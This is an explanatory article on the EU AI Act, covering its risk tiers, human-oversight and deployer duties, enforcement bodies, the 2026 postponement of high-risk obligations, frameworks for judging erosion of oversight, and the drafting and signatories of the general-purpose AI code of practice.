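# Delays and simplification of the EU AI Act as a test of whether oversight of AI is eroding

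## The AI Act's duties, enforcers and original timetable

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. In July 2026, the EU's legislators postponed its main part, the duties for high-risk AI systems, before those duties began to apply. People disagree about whether the postponement weakened human control of AI or only gave companies and regulators time they needed.

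The European Commission, the EU's executive, published a draft of the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, reached a compromise in December 2023 and signed the text in June 2024. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, traces the law to gaps in existing legislation on the harm that AI could do to health, safety and fundamental rights such as privacy, and to the EU's fear that member states would each write their own rules and split the single market. According to the first recital of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the regulation therefore prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless it explicitly authorises them to. A national parliament that finds the European timetable too slow has limited room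 to pass its own AI rules, although it can still pass labour laws, protections for minors and other laws whose aims differ from the Act's.

### The tiers

Smuha describes the Act as essentially product safety law. Much like older EU laws on toys and cars, it requires makers to ensure an AI system is safe before they sell it, and the requirements grow with the risk. Under the Act, an AI system is software that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, which excludes programs that only execute rules written by people. The two main roles with responsibilities under the Act are the provider, which develops a system or model and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses a system in its own work. For example, a firm that sells software for sorting job applications is a provider, and an employer that uses it is a deployer.

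Prohibited practices are at the top of the scale. For example, employers may not use AI to read their staff's emotions. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine such practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet. Eight were in the original law. In 2026, legislators added the ninth, which covers systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Many of the original bans have exceptions.

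The next tier is high-risk AI, which a system can enter by two routes. It may serve as a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that is already regulated under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act. Or it may serve a purpose in one of the areas listed in Annex III, which include recruitment (and so cover the CV-sorting software), education, credit scoring and policing.

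Article 50 sets out a third group of rules, on transparency. People must know when they are talking to a chatbot, and providers of systems that generate synthetic images, sound, video or text must mark the output as artificial. The tiers place no new requirements on systems outside all these groups.

The Act regulates general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, separately from this scale. The 2021 draft did not cover them, and legislators added them after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and the Commission can also designate a model as posing such risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also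 evaluate them, test them adversarially, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

Which duties the 2026 postponement affected depends on the distinction between models and systems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out several steps with little human involvement, running on another company's model. The law regulates the agent and the model separately. If the agent screens job applicants, its provider must meet the high-risk duties, while the company behind the model is separately responsible for the model.

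### What the law requires of high-risk systems

Before putting a high-risk system on the market, its provider must set up a process for managing risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and give deployers the information they need. The system must also allow human oversight and be adequately accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks. Providers must register their systems in an EU database. Public authorities, and deployers that use the systems to assess creditworthiness or set certain insurance prices, must assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use.

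Article 14, on human oversight, concerns operator oversight, meaning the supervision of a particular AI system by the people using it. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the first paragraph requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in normal use and under misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The second paragraph gives special weight to risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements, so oversight is meant to catch what testing and data checks missed.

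Providers can meet the duty by building a safeguard into the system, where this is technically feasible, or by specifying a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second employee look at every rejection. They can also do both. The measures must fit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it runs.

The fourth paragraph contains the core of the article, a list of what the overseer must be able to do. Take a recruiter who works with the CV-sorting software:

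- She must be able to understand what the software can and cannot do, well enough to monitor it and notice when something goes wrong, such as a sudden run of low scores for applicants from one country.
- She must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it. The article mentions in particular systems that supply recommendations for human decisions, which is exactly her situation.
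- She must be able to interpret a score correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available.
- She must be able to override the software: to leave it unused in a given case, or to disregard or reverse its output.
- She must be able to stop it, through a stop button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state.

Halting a sorting tool safely is trivial, but stopping a surgical robot abruptly could injure someone, so its provider has to work out in advance how it can stop safely.

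All five items are abilities, so on the wording of Article 14 alone, the recruiter does not have to review each ranking, and an employer could comply even if she overrode the software only once a year. The provider has to enable her only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article does not specify how quickly she must be able to intervene or how many errors she should catch. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, where the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

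Article 14 would achieve little without somebody at the controls, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out what deployers owe. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters as much as training here, since a recruiter whose manager punishes every departure from the ranking cannot really override it. Deployers must also:

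- make sure that input data under their control are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and alert the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority if they have reason to think it presents a risk;
- report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise;
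- tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace;
- tell people when an Annex III system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

Public authorities may not use a system that must be registered in the EU database but is not. Police forces that use biometrics to search recorded material for a suspect also need authorisation, either beforehand or within 48 hours, from a court or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and subject to court review. They do not need it when they are first identifying a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. They may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the system's output. Article 26 is looser for most other deployers and leaves them free to organise their own staff and resources when they carry out the oversight measures that the provider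 has specified.

Both articles rely on a person being able to follow what the system is doing, and AI agents make this harder because they complete intermediate steps without asking anyone. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts untraceably during use cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. No court has tested this legal analysis, but it suggests that Article 14 could constrain newer systems more than its mild wording implies.

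### Who enforces what

Public oversight, like the people using a system, is one line of control over AI. It is the power of legislators, regulators and courts to find out what AI developers and users do and to make them change it. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes a hybrid arrangement in which national authorities enforce most rules on AI systems and the Commission enforces the rules on models.

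Each member state has to designate at least one notifying authority and one market surveillance authority. The notifying authority approves independent organisations, called notified bodies, to assess systems before they reach the market where the Act requires an outside check. The market surveillance authority oversees systems already on the market. It can demand documents, evaluate a system and impose fines, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain to it. A separate authority may do this work for banks or the police.

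The AI Office, part of the Commission, alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Two expert bodies support the system but cannot give orders. The AI Board, with one representative per member state, coordinates national authorities and advises on how to apply the Act. The Scientific Panel, made up of independent experts selected by the Commission, advises the AI Office, and national authorities when they ask. An advisory forum includes companies, civil society and academics.

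The highest fines under the Act reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. But enforcement is hard to predict from the maximum fine, because each of the 27 member states has to find the staff to investigate. Marcelin reports researchers' concern that this largely decentralised design could produce uneven enforcement. A company selling the same hiring software in two countries could face an active authority in one and an idle one in the other.

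### What a harmonised standard does

The Act states its high-risk requirements as goals, such as that a system be "effectively overseen". Harmonised standards are meant to turn these goals into specifics, such as a screen layout, a training manual and a test procedure. The European standards organisations draft the standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity under Article 40. This means authorities assume the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show that it does not.

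Two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards for the AI Act in a joint committee. Their draft prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, so it is the draft most likely to determine what Article 14 requires of engineers in practice. Other drafts cover risk management, data quality, bias, accuracy and cybersecurity.

Use of a standard is voluntary, and as Nannini and colleagues point out, the adopted regulation fixes the legal requirements whatever happens to the draft standards. A provider can comply without a standard, but it has to defend its own reading of the law, which costs more and leaves it less sure of the result. Much of the later argument about postponement concerns how much weight to give that uncertainty. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the regulation and moved the dates. In its second recital, the legislators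 say that late standards and late national preparations made the burden heavier than they had expected, and that further measures are compatible with the same level of protection.

### The original timetable

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties bind only from their application dates, which Article 113 sets separately for each group of provisions. The table follows the article's original wording, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, and the pre-amendment version of the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

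| Application date | Main content | Provisions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and prohibited practices | Chapters I and II |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers; rules on notified bodies; governance; penalties, except fines on model providers | Chapter III Section 4, Chapters V, VII and XII, and Article 78; Article 101 excepted |
| 2 August 2026 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems; transparency duties; support for innovation; start of national and EU enforcement | All provisions without a date of their own |
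| 2 August 2027 | High-risk duties for AI in products regulated under Annex I | Article 6(1) and the corresponding obligations |

The last two rows covered most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 26. The 2026 amendment did not change the wording of Article 14. It delayed the article's application to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Under Article 111(2), systems that predate the application date are exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly, so a later date exempts more systems.

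Under the original timetable, some duties applied before the powers to enforce them. Model providers had to comply with Chapter V from 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to investigate them are in Chapter IX, which had no early start date and so applied only from 2 August 2026. Article 101, on fines for model providers, also applied only from that date, because Article 113 excluded it from the early start of the penalties chapter. For a year, a provider that withheld its documentation would have been breaking the law, but the Commission could not have used the Act's investigative powers against it or fined it. The bans on prohibited practices also applied before they could be fully enforced: the bans started in February 2025, the penalties chapter in August 2025, and the Act's market surveillance rules in August 2026. Parliament and the Council accepted these gaps in 2024, two years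 before they postponed any of the Act's deadlines.

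## What would count as erosion of human oversight

Whether the 2026 postponement eroded human oversight of AI depends on what the new dates are compared with and which kind of oversight is meant. It could be operator oversight, such as a recruiter overruling a ranking, or public oversight, such as an authority demanding a company's documents.

A law can weaken one kind of oversight and strengthen the other. Suppose a country requires a trained officer on the bridge of every ferry that an autopilot steers. Its parliament then passes a law that drops this requirement for crossings of less than an hour. The same law requires ferry companies to report every near-collision to the maritime inspectorate, and it allows the inspectorate to ground any ferry. On short crossings, nobody on board can now take the wheel. But the inspectorate, which used to learn about near-collisions from the newspapers,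 can follow them as they happen and stop the ferries responsible. Whether this law reduced oversight depends on which kind is meant.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six existing arrangements for governing AI and breaks public accountability into three conditions. Outsiders must be able to observe what the accountable party does, a competent body must be able to make that party justify itself, and that body must be able to impose consequences. The ferry law meets the first and third conditions, but to meet the second it would need a hearing at which the company has to explain itself.

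One of Rost's cases, the use of COMPAS in some American courts, is the reverse of the ferries. The program estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use it only as advice and required written warnings about its limits, so a judge can still disregard the score. Public oversight is much weaker, because the developer claims the method as a trade secret, defendants cannot inspect it, and no authority systematically investigates its errors.

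### Gradual loss in writing on AI

Researchers who write about AI have not agreed on a definition of erosion. According to Rost, existing assessments judge each governance arrangement by criteria specific to that case, so there is no common standard for comparing them. Without one, it is also hard to tell whether a single arrangement has weakened over time.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) gives the broadest account of slow loss, arguing that even incremental AI development could end in an existential catastrophe because people would gradually lose their influence over the main systems of society. Current trends and incentives could be enough to cause this, without a hostile AI or a sudden breakthrough. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one such path through the economy, in which companies adopt AI widely because it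 is capable, and people lose their jobs and eventually cannot pay for basic needs.

The two works differ, however, on what the danger is. For Kulveit and colleagues, the loss of influence is itself the catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization* describes small disruptions that weaken society's resilience until some critical event sets off the catastrophe, so a society could look stable until shortly before the end. A critique of these scenarios, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Legislators could interrupt it, and Kulveit and colleagues count comprehensive regulation among the remedies, so on their account a delay to regulation matters. But their account is about whole societies and gives no way to tell whether a particular delay of 12 or 16 months is a step towards disempowerment or an ordinary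 adjustment. Political scientists have studied losses on that smaller scale for much longer.

### Lawful steps, drift and dismantling

Democratic backsliding is the state's weakening or removal of the institutions that sustain a democracy. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) shows that its form has changed since the Cold War. Open-ended military coups have become rarer, and a slower process, which Bermeo calls executive aggrandizement, has become more common. In this process, elected leaders weaken the checks on their own power one at a time, through votes, decrees and referendums. In Turkey, a 2010 referendum gave the president the power to name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister more control over judicial appointments and discipline, and within six months more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts.

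Bermeo argues that such changes are hard to resist partly because they are hard to recognise. Established democracies routinely change their laws on elections, media and associations, and proving that a change has a bad purpose is often difficult. Each step may also seem too technical to prompt street protests. A lawful vote on AI rules therefore does not settle whether oversight was weakened, and judging that requires looking at a series of changes as well as at each change alone.

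Bermeo also gives a reason to be wary of promises to restore something later. She examined twelve successful coups in democracies between 1990 and 2012 whose leaders had promised new elections. In Haiti, the coup's leaders never kept the promise. Elsewhere the wait ranged from five months to more than six years, and the coup's leaders or their favourites won half of the elections that Western observers rated acceptable. Postponing a safety rule is very different from a coup, but both carry the risk that those who benefit from a suspension get a say in when it ends.

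Backsliding involves somebody changing the rules, but oversight can also shrink while the rules stay the same. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, calls this drift, meaning that a policy's operation or effects change although its structure does not, usually because the society around it has changed. His main example is a 1974 American law on employee benefits. A little-noticed clause exempted health plans from state regulation if the employer financed them directly. Employers rushed to set up such plans, and then only had to stop Congress from revising the clause, which they did fairly easily. Fewer and fewer workers shared their medical risks with people at other firms, although Congress had not voted to bring that about.

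Operator oversight can drift in the same way. Suppose the ferry law says that a trained officer must be able to take over from the autopilot at any time. When parliament passes it, each officer stands on the bridge of one ferry. Ten years later, an officer on shore watches forty ferries on screens. She can still take over any one of them, so the company complies, but she cannot take over three at once. Rost describes a related problem with AI oversight, which assumes that the overseer can evaluate the system. This becomes less true as the system's abilities outgrow the overseer's. Rost offers this pattern as a hypothesis because it comes from six cases rated by one person, and the most capable systems also had some of the weakest institutions around them.

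Hacker warns against assuming that every gap between a policy and the world is deliberate. Drift becomes a political act when someone sees the gap and stops others from fixing it. He expects opponents of a policy to rely on drift when the policy is hard to redirect from within and the political system makes formal changes difficult. Opponents have less need of drift where a legislature can amend a law fairly quickly. A postponement combines formal change with drift, because legislators rewrite the start date and the technology keeps changing until the new date arrives.

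The third idea is policy dismantling, which *Dismantling Public Policy* (Bauer, Jordan and colleagues, 2012) defines as cutting, reducing or completely removing existing policy. *Policy dismantling at EU level* (Gravey and Jordan, 2019) describes a scheme by the political scientists Michael Bauer and Christoph Knill that sorts dismantling strategies by whether politicians consciously decide to dismantle and whether they want people to notice. In active dismantling, politicians openly decide to cut a policy. In symbolic dismantling, they announce cuts or commission reports but change nothing. In dismantling by default, they make no decision, seek no attention and let a policy weaken during their time in office. Politicians may also decide to dismantle a policy but hide the decision, for instance by leaving it to an agency that few people watch.

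Dismantling by default is the hardest of these to establish because it involves no vote. *Inaction and public policy* (McConnell and 't Hart, 2019) traces inaction to several sources: individuals coping with pressure, organisations that handle information badly, governments that keep issues off the agenda, and networks whose members fail to coordinate. An understaffed regulator could fit any of these. The same missing inspection might result from a political choice in one country and from disorganisation in another.

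Demands to cut rules are also poor evidence that anyone has cut them. Gravey and Jordan studied EU environmental law from 1992 to 2016, using official documents and 17 interviews, and found no significant dismantling despite repeated calls for it. In 1992, the British government asked the Commission to list laws to cut. The Commission named only 20 proposals that could be dropped and made vague promises to update existing laws. Dissatisfied, the British listed 37 existing laws and 34 proposals that they wanted removed or weakened. Gravey and Jordan conclude that the early attempts were largely symbolic and that later ones failed to win enough support. Some of the targeted laws became stricter. Environmental law up to 2016 may be a poor guide to digital law in 2026, but the case is a good reason to judge an amendment by its adopted text and its effects rather than by speeches about red tape.

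These ideas support defining erosion as a lasting loss of operator or public oversight through lawful decisions or omissions. It does not require bad intent, because drift and neglect can leave people with as little control as a deliberate cut. People must lose an actual ability to oversee, so abolishing a form that every supervisor signed unread would not count. Calling a change erosion does not settle whether it was worthwhile, since a parliament may knowingly give up some oversight for cheaper ferries.

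### A loss compared with what?

Whether delaying the AI Act's high-risk duties counts as a loss depends on the baseline. Compared with the timetable that legislators enacted in 2024, people lose 16 months of the protection that the duties for hiring software and other Annex III systems would have provided. They lose nothing compared with the law before 2024, because the duties did not exist then. A third baseline, which nobody can observe, is what would have happened if the duties had applied on time while the standards and authorities were unready.

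The ferry example shows why the third comparison is so uncertain. Suppose 100 ferries must carry an officer from January, and only 30 have found one by December. If parliament postpones the rule, perhaps 10 keep their officers anyway and 90 sail without one. If parliament keeps the date and the inspectorate enforces it strictly, the unready ferries must find an officer or stay in harbour, so none sails unsupervised. If parliament keeps the date and the inspectorate does nothing, 70 sail without an officer or with an unqualified person posing as one. The delay therefore adds 90 unsupervised ferries compared with strict enforcement, but only 20 compared with no enforcement.

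Even the figure of 30 depends partly on whether companies expect a delay. Those that do have little reason to hire, so rumours of a delay can leave them unprepared, and their lack of preparation later becomes a justification for the delay.

None of the baselines is right for every purpose. The law as it stood before the duty was passed is the weakest, because even a fifty-year postponement would not count as erosion against it. The enacted timetable shows what legislators promised and then withdrew, but using it as the baseline assumes that every date was reasonable, including one that nobody could have met. The comparison with what would otherwise have happened is closest to what people experience, but it is also the easiest to distort, because each side can imagine the enforcement that suits its argument.

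The definition of dismantling has the same problem. It covers existing policy, and a duty that legislators have enacted but that does not yet bind anyone only partly qualifies. The British list of 1992 separated existing laws from proposals, and such a duty fits neither category. Hacker's work suggests another baseline, the law's original aim. If parliament wanted someone to be able to prevent collisions at crossings, one can count the crossings that have such a person, whatever the statute requires that year.

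### Six questions for judging a delay

Six questions follow from these ideas, though none of the works above proposes them as a test. To illustrate them, suppose the ferry law was due to apply from 1 January 2030, but in 2029 parliament postpones it to 1 January 2032.

1. Is the duty lost, or only later? If every ferry must carry an officer from 2032, passengers lose two years of protection. But suppose the law exempts any ferry already in service on the start date. A ferry launched in 2031 would have had to carry an officer under the old date. Under the new one it may sail without an officer until it goes to the scrapyard thirty years later, so for its passengers the duty is gone. The new date may not hold either, and a second postponement for the same reason would be a sign that parliament is abandoning the rule.

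2. Can the loss be recovered? Companies can hire officers in 2032. They cannot reconstruct records of near-collisions that nobody kept in 2030, and if the nautical college closes its course for lack of students, the country will need years to train officers again. There is a political side to this as well. Like the American employers with their own health plans, the ferry companies may by then have built their business around the gap and have every reason to defend it. Bermeo is fairly optimistic about recovery as long as elections remain competitive and civil society has room to organise.

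3. Was the stated reason real, and was it within the rule-maker's control? Parliament says that the country has too few trained officers. If the college has trained 900 officers for 400 ferries, this is a pretext. If it has trained 50, the shortage is real, and one has to ask who caused it. Perhaps the transport ministry promised to open the college in 2027 and never did. That excuses the companies, which could not hire people who did not exist, but it does not excuse the government. It would also set a bad precedent, because a ministry that disliked a rule could get it postponed by failing to prepare for it.

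4. What did people get in exchange? Parliament might keep the 2030 date for the largest ferries, or require near-collision reports from all of them in the meantime. Both would reduce the harm from the delay, though reports are no full substitute for an officer, because the inspectorate reads them after the event. A cut in harbour fees would please the companies and do nothing for oversight. Nor should a concession count for much if parliament was going to make it anyway.

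5. Was the procedure open? Parliament could publish the figures on trained officers, hear from companies and crews, and hold a recorded vote. It could also put the new date into an annex to the budget and pass it at midnight. Both routes are lawful, and both delay the rule by two years. Openness does not make the loss any smaller, but it allows people to notice the loss, check the reasons and campaign to reverse it. A hidden change is also more likely to be one that its sponsors could not have defended.

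6. How much did the thing governed change meanwhile? If autopilots steer 5 percent of ferries in 2030 and still steer 5 percent in 2032, the delay costs roughly what it seemed to cost on the day of the vote. If they steer 60 percent by 2032, many more passengers have crossed without anyone able to intervene. The rule may also no longer fit. Companies may have moved their officers to control rooms on shore by then, so that a duty written for people on the bridge starts to apply when most bridges are empty.

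## The code of practice for general-purpose AI models

The EU missed a deadline under the AI Act more than a year before it postponed the high-risk duties. The Act called for a code of practice for general-purpose AI models by 2 May 2025, but the code came out on 10 July. Model providers can voluntarily sign and follow the code to show that they meet their legal duties. The Act states those duties briefly. For example, it requires every provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law but does not list the websites that a provider's crawlers must avoid. The code was supposed to supply this kind of detail before the duties applied on 2 August 2025. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes the code as a tool for use while outside bodies are still developing technical standards.

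### Ten months of drafting

The AI Office organised the work and appointed 13 independent experts to write the code and lead four working groups. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a March 2025 description of the process, dates the call for participants to 30 July 2024 and the opening meeting to 30 September. Nearly 1,000 participants joined, including model providers, companies that build on their models, rights holders, civil society groups and academics. They could comment in working group meetings or in writing within two weeks.

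Model providers also met the chairs in separate workshops during each drafting round, the first on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft. The Commission justified this by saying that the code was mainly addressed to them. This argument has some merit, since a developer knows better than a consumer group which tests are feasible. But the workshops also gave the companies that the code would constrain more time with its drafters than anyone else had.

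The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) dates the first draft to 14 November 2024 and the second to 19 December. The Commission expected the third in the week of 17 February 2025, but it appeared on 11 March. According to the opening statement of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs counted fewer written submissions in each round, with 427 in the initial consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

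The fourth and final version was due on 2 May but was postponed. Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of ‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’* reported many criticisms of the text and an intense lobbying campaign by large technology companies, which several associations and NGOs had denounced. The Commission did not officially explain the delay. *GPAI Code of Practice delayed*, a note by the law firm Stevens & Bolton, mentions the common assumption that the Commission wanted more time to consult stakeholders, including the major model providers. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the delay was due to lobbying and how much to the difficulty of the task.

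The code was difficult to draft. Marcelin and Apraxine (2025), in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a note from the European Parliament's research service, cite experts involved in the drafting who said that nobody had turned legal rules into detailed guidelines for general-purpose AI before. The politics had also changed since the Act was adopted. In April 2025, the Commission published a plan to make Europe a leading AI continent, partly by cutting red tape, so the experts were adding detail to a law that the Commission wanted to simplify. Several European industries asked for a pause in the Act's implementation. In July 2025, the Commission replied that the legal deadlines stood, but it was willing to discuss when the code should take effect and suggested the end of 2025.

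The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) announced the final text on 10 July, 69 days late. On 1 August, the Commission and the AI Board declared the code adequate. The duties applied the next day, as planned, so providers had 23 days with the final text instead of three months.

The code's late publication mattered less than it might seem, because the AI Office would not gain its enforcement powers for another year, or for two years over models already on the market. Even so, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA Europe), a lobby group for technology companies, cited the late publication to argue for further delay. *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Andrews) quotes CCIA Europe's policy manager, Boniface de Champris, complaining that companies are "left in the dark" and need a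 fair period to comply. The complaint had some merit, since the companies had not set the publication date. But the industry had also spent months asking for changes to the text, and answering such requests takes time.

### What the final text contains

The code has three chapters. The first two, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, is only for the few whose models are classed as posing systemic risk.

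Under the transparency chapter, a provider fills in a standard form on each model, covering its licence, technical specifications, data, computing power and energy use. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the provider must keep this documentation for at least ten years and give it on request to the AI Office and to companies that build on the model. Free, open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

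The safety chapter, the most ambitious, requires each signatory to write a framework for finding, assessing and reducing systemic risks. It names four that every signatory must assess: loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The signatory must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and estimate when its models might exceed the highest risk level it has defined. For example, a developer might define a level at which a model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and estimate that its models will reach that level in a year. The developer would then have a year to prepare safeguards, and the AI Office could compare the forecast with what happens.

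The chapter also covers the company's internal organisation. The European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) examines Commitment 8, which requires a provider to assign four responsibilities: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The people assigned these responsibilities must receive enough staff, money, information and computing power to carry them out. Without this rule, a company could publish an excellent framework but give the work to one junior employee with no access to the models.

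### How the text moved between drafts

Changes between drafts matter for public oversight because the AI Office can more easily hold a company to a precise promise than to a general one. The final code is weaker than an earlier draft, or than members of the European Parliament (MEPs) expected, on three of the four points below, and the result is mixed on the other, copyright.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included preliminary examples of performance indicators, some of them quantitative, for judging whether a provider was carrying out its commitments. The experts removed them in the third draft, which the chairs presented as an effort to streamline and simplify the code. Simpler text is easier to follow, but without indicators a company and a regulator have no shared measure for resolving a disagreement about whether the company has done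 enough.

The number of commitments also fell. The third draft, published by the European Commission, had two for all providers and 16 on systemic risk. The final code has twelve in total, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. This is weak evidence that the code requires less of companies, because the experts could have merged commitments without changing their substance. Marcelin and Apraxine still count 40 separate measures in the final text.

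There is better evidence that the rules on risk frameworks became less precise. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes its code of practice for general purpose AI*, a law firm's analysis, finds that the final code has "stripped back" the detail on what these frameworks should include and relies more on general principles. A group of MEPs complained of weaker provisions on assessing and mitigating risk. CCIA Europe, which wanted a lighter code, acknowledged that the safety measures had been streamlined, though it still found the whole code too prescriptive. These three had different interests but agreed on the direction of the change, so the rules probably did loosen.

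One clause helps compensate for the code's missing detail. Andrews reports that signatories accept a "purposive interpretation" of the safety chapter, meaning that they read its commitments in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. A company could not easily defend a worthless test by saying that the code did not forbid it. How much the clause helps depends on whether the AI Office is willing to argue about the code's aims with companies that know their models far better than it does.

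The same MEPs complained most sharply about public transparency, alleging that the Commission had allowed elements of it to be removed at the last minute. They included Axel Voss as well as Brando Benifei, who had helped to lead Parliament's negotiations on the Act. Their letter also said that nobody had consulted Parliament on these significant changes, while most providers had reportedly received the full text of the final draft. If so, the companies saw the last changes before the legislators whose law the code was supposed to implement.

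Under the final text, the AI Office can obtain a provider's documentation by making a request that states its legal basis, but journalists and researchers cannot. They can still read the summary of training content that providers must publish, because the Act itself requires it and the code could not remove that requirement. On this point, the final code largely preserves the regulator's access to information about the companies but reduces everyone else's.

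Both sides were unhappy with the copyright provisions. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Published first draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice including transparency obligations*, the first draft required providers to obtain authorisation from rights holders where the law demanded it. The final chapter is more practical. Signatories promise that their crawlers will obey robots.txt, a file that specifies which pages of a website crawlers should not visit, and will follow other suitable machine-readable signals. They may not get around paywalls, and they must exclude websites known for distributing pirated works. They must also reduce the risk that a model reproduces protected material and set up a contact point for complaints.

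Rights holders argued that robots.txt, which was not designed for copyright, gave them too little choice. But they had not agreed on a replacement, and a researcher cited by Marcelin and Apraxine had found six other standards in use. CCIA Europe thought the rules on complaints and opt-outs had become worse for companies, and Benifei believed MEPs had secured important copyright protections, so the copyright chapter did not simply follow the developers' wishes. The rights holders' division also weakened their position, because the experts could not write a replacement standard into the code until rights holders had chosen one.

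Benifei concluded that model providers had "obtained important concessions" and therefore had no excuse for ignoring the code. Civil society groups acknowledged improvements in the final version but remained dissatisfied. Some technology companies welcomed the changes, while others still said the code went beyond the Act.

### What a signature does in law

Signing the code changes how a provider shows that it has met its duties under the Act, but the duties are the same for companies that refuse to sign. A company that has signed fills in the code's form when it releases a model, and the AI Office checks the form. A company that has not signed writes its own documentation and has to persuade the AI Office that this covers everything the Act requires, so it has more to explain even if its work is equally good.

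The European Commission promises in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* that its enforcement for signatories will focus on monitoring whether they follow the code. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, adds that under the Commission's guidelines, signatories can expect more trust, while non-signatories can expect more frequent and more detailed requests for information. This gives companies a reason to sign, but it also means the regulator plans to look less closely at most of the leading developers.

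Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*, another law firm's note, warns that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The code therefore gives signatories weaker protection than a harmonised standard, which carries a presumption of conformity. Even if a signatory follows the code faithfully, the Commission or a court could read the Act more strictly.

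The Commission can also approve the code through an implementing act, a binding measure that would give the code general validity throughout the EU. It would first have to submit the draft measure to a committee of experts from the member states, who could reject it by a qualified majority.

The code already affects companies that have not signed it. When the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, it expected providers either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler represents providers in their dealings with the office, so he has seen such requests first-hand. A voluntary code can become the standard for every provider if the regulator has no other detailed description of good practice.

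Still, neither the code nor a company's signature on it shows that the company's reports about itself are true. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter of November 2026 in which several NGOs, two MEPs and a number of researchers point out that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. The letter's signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

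### Who signed and who did not

The first list of signatories appeared on 1 August 2025. Kroet (2025), writing for Euronews, counted about 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. By September 2026, the list on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 names. The page does not explain the difference, but it includes a notice that new signatures can take time to appear. The four large companies that Kroet named are still listed, as are Anthropic, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI, so the shorter list does not reflect withdrawals by the industry's leaders. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not listed.

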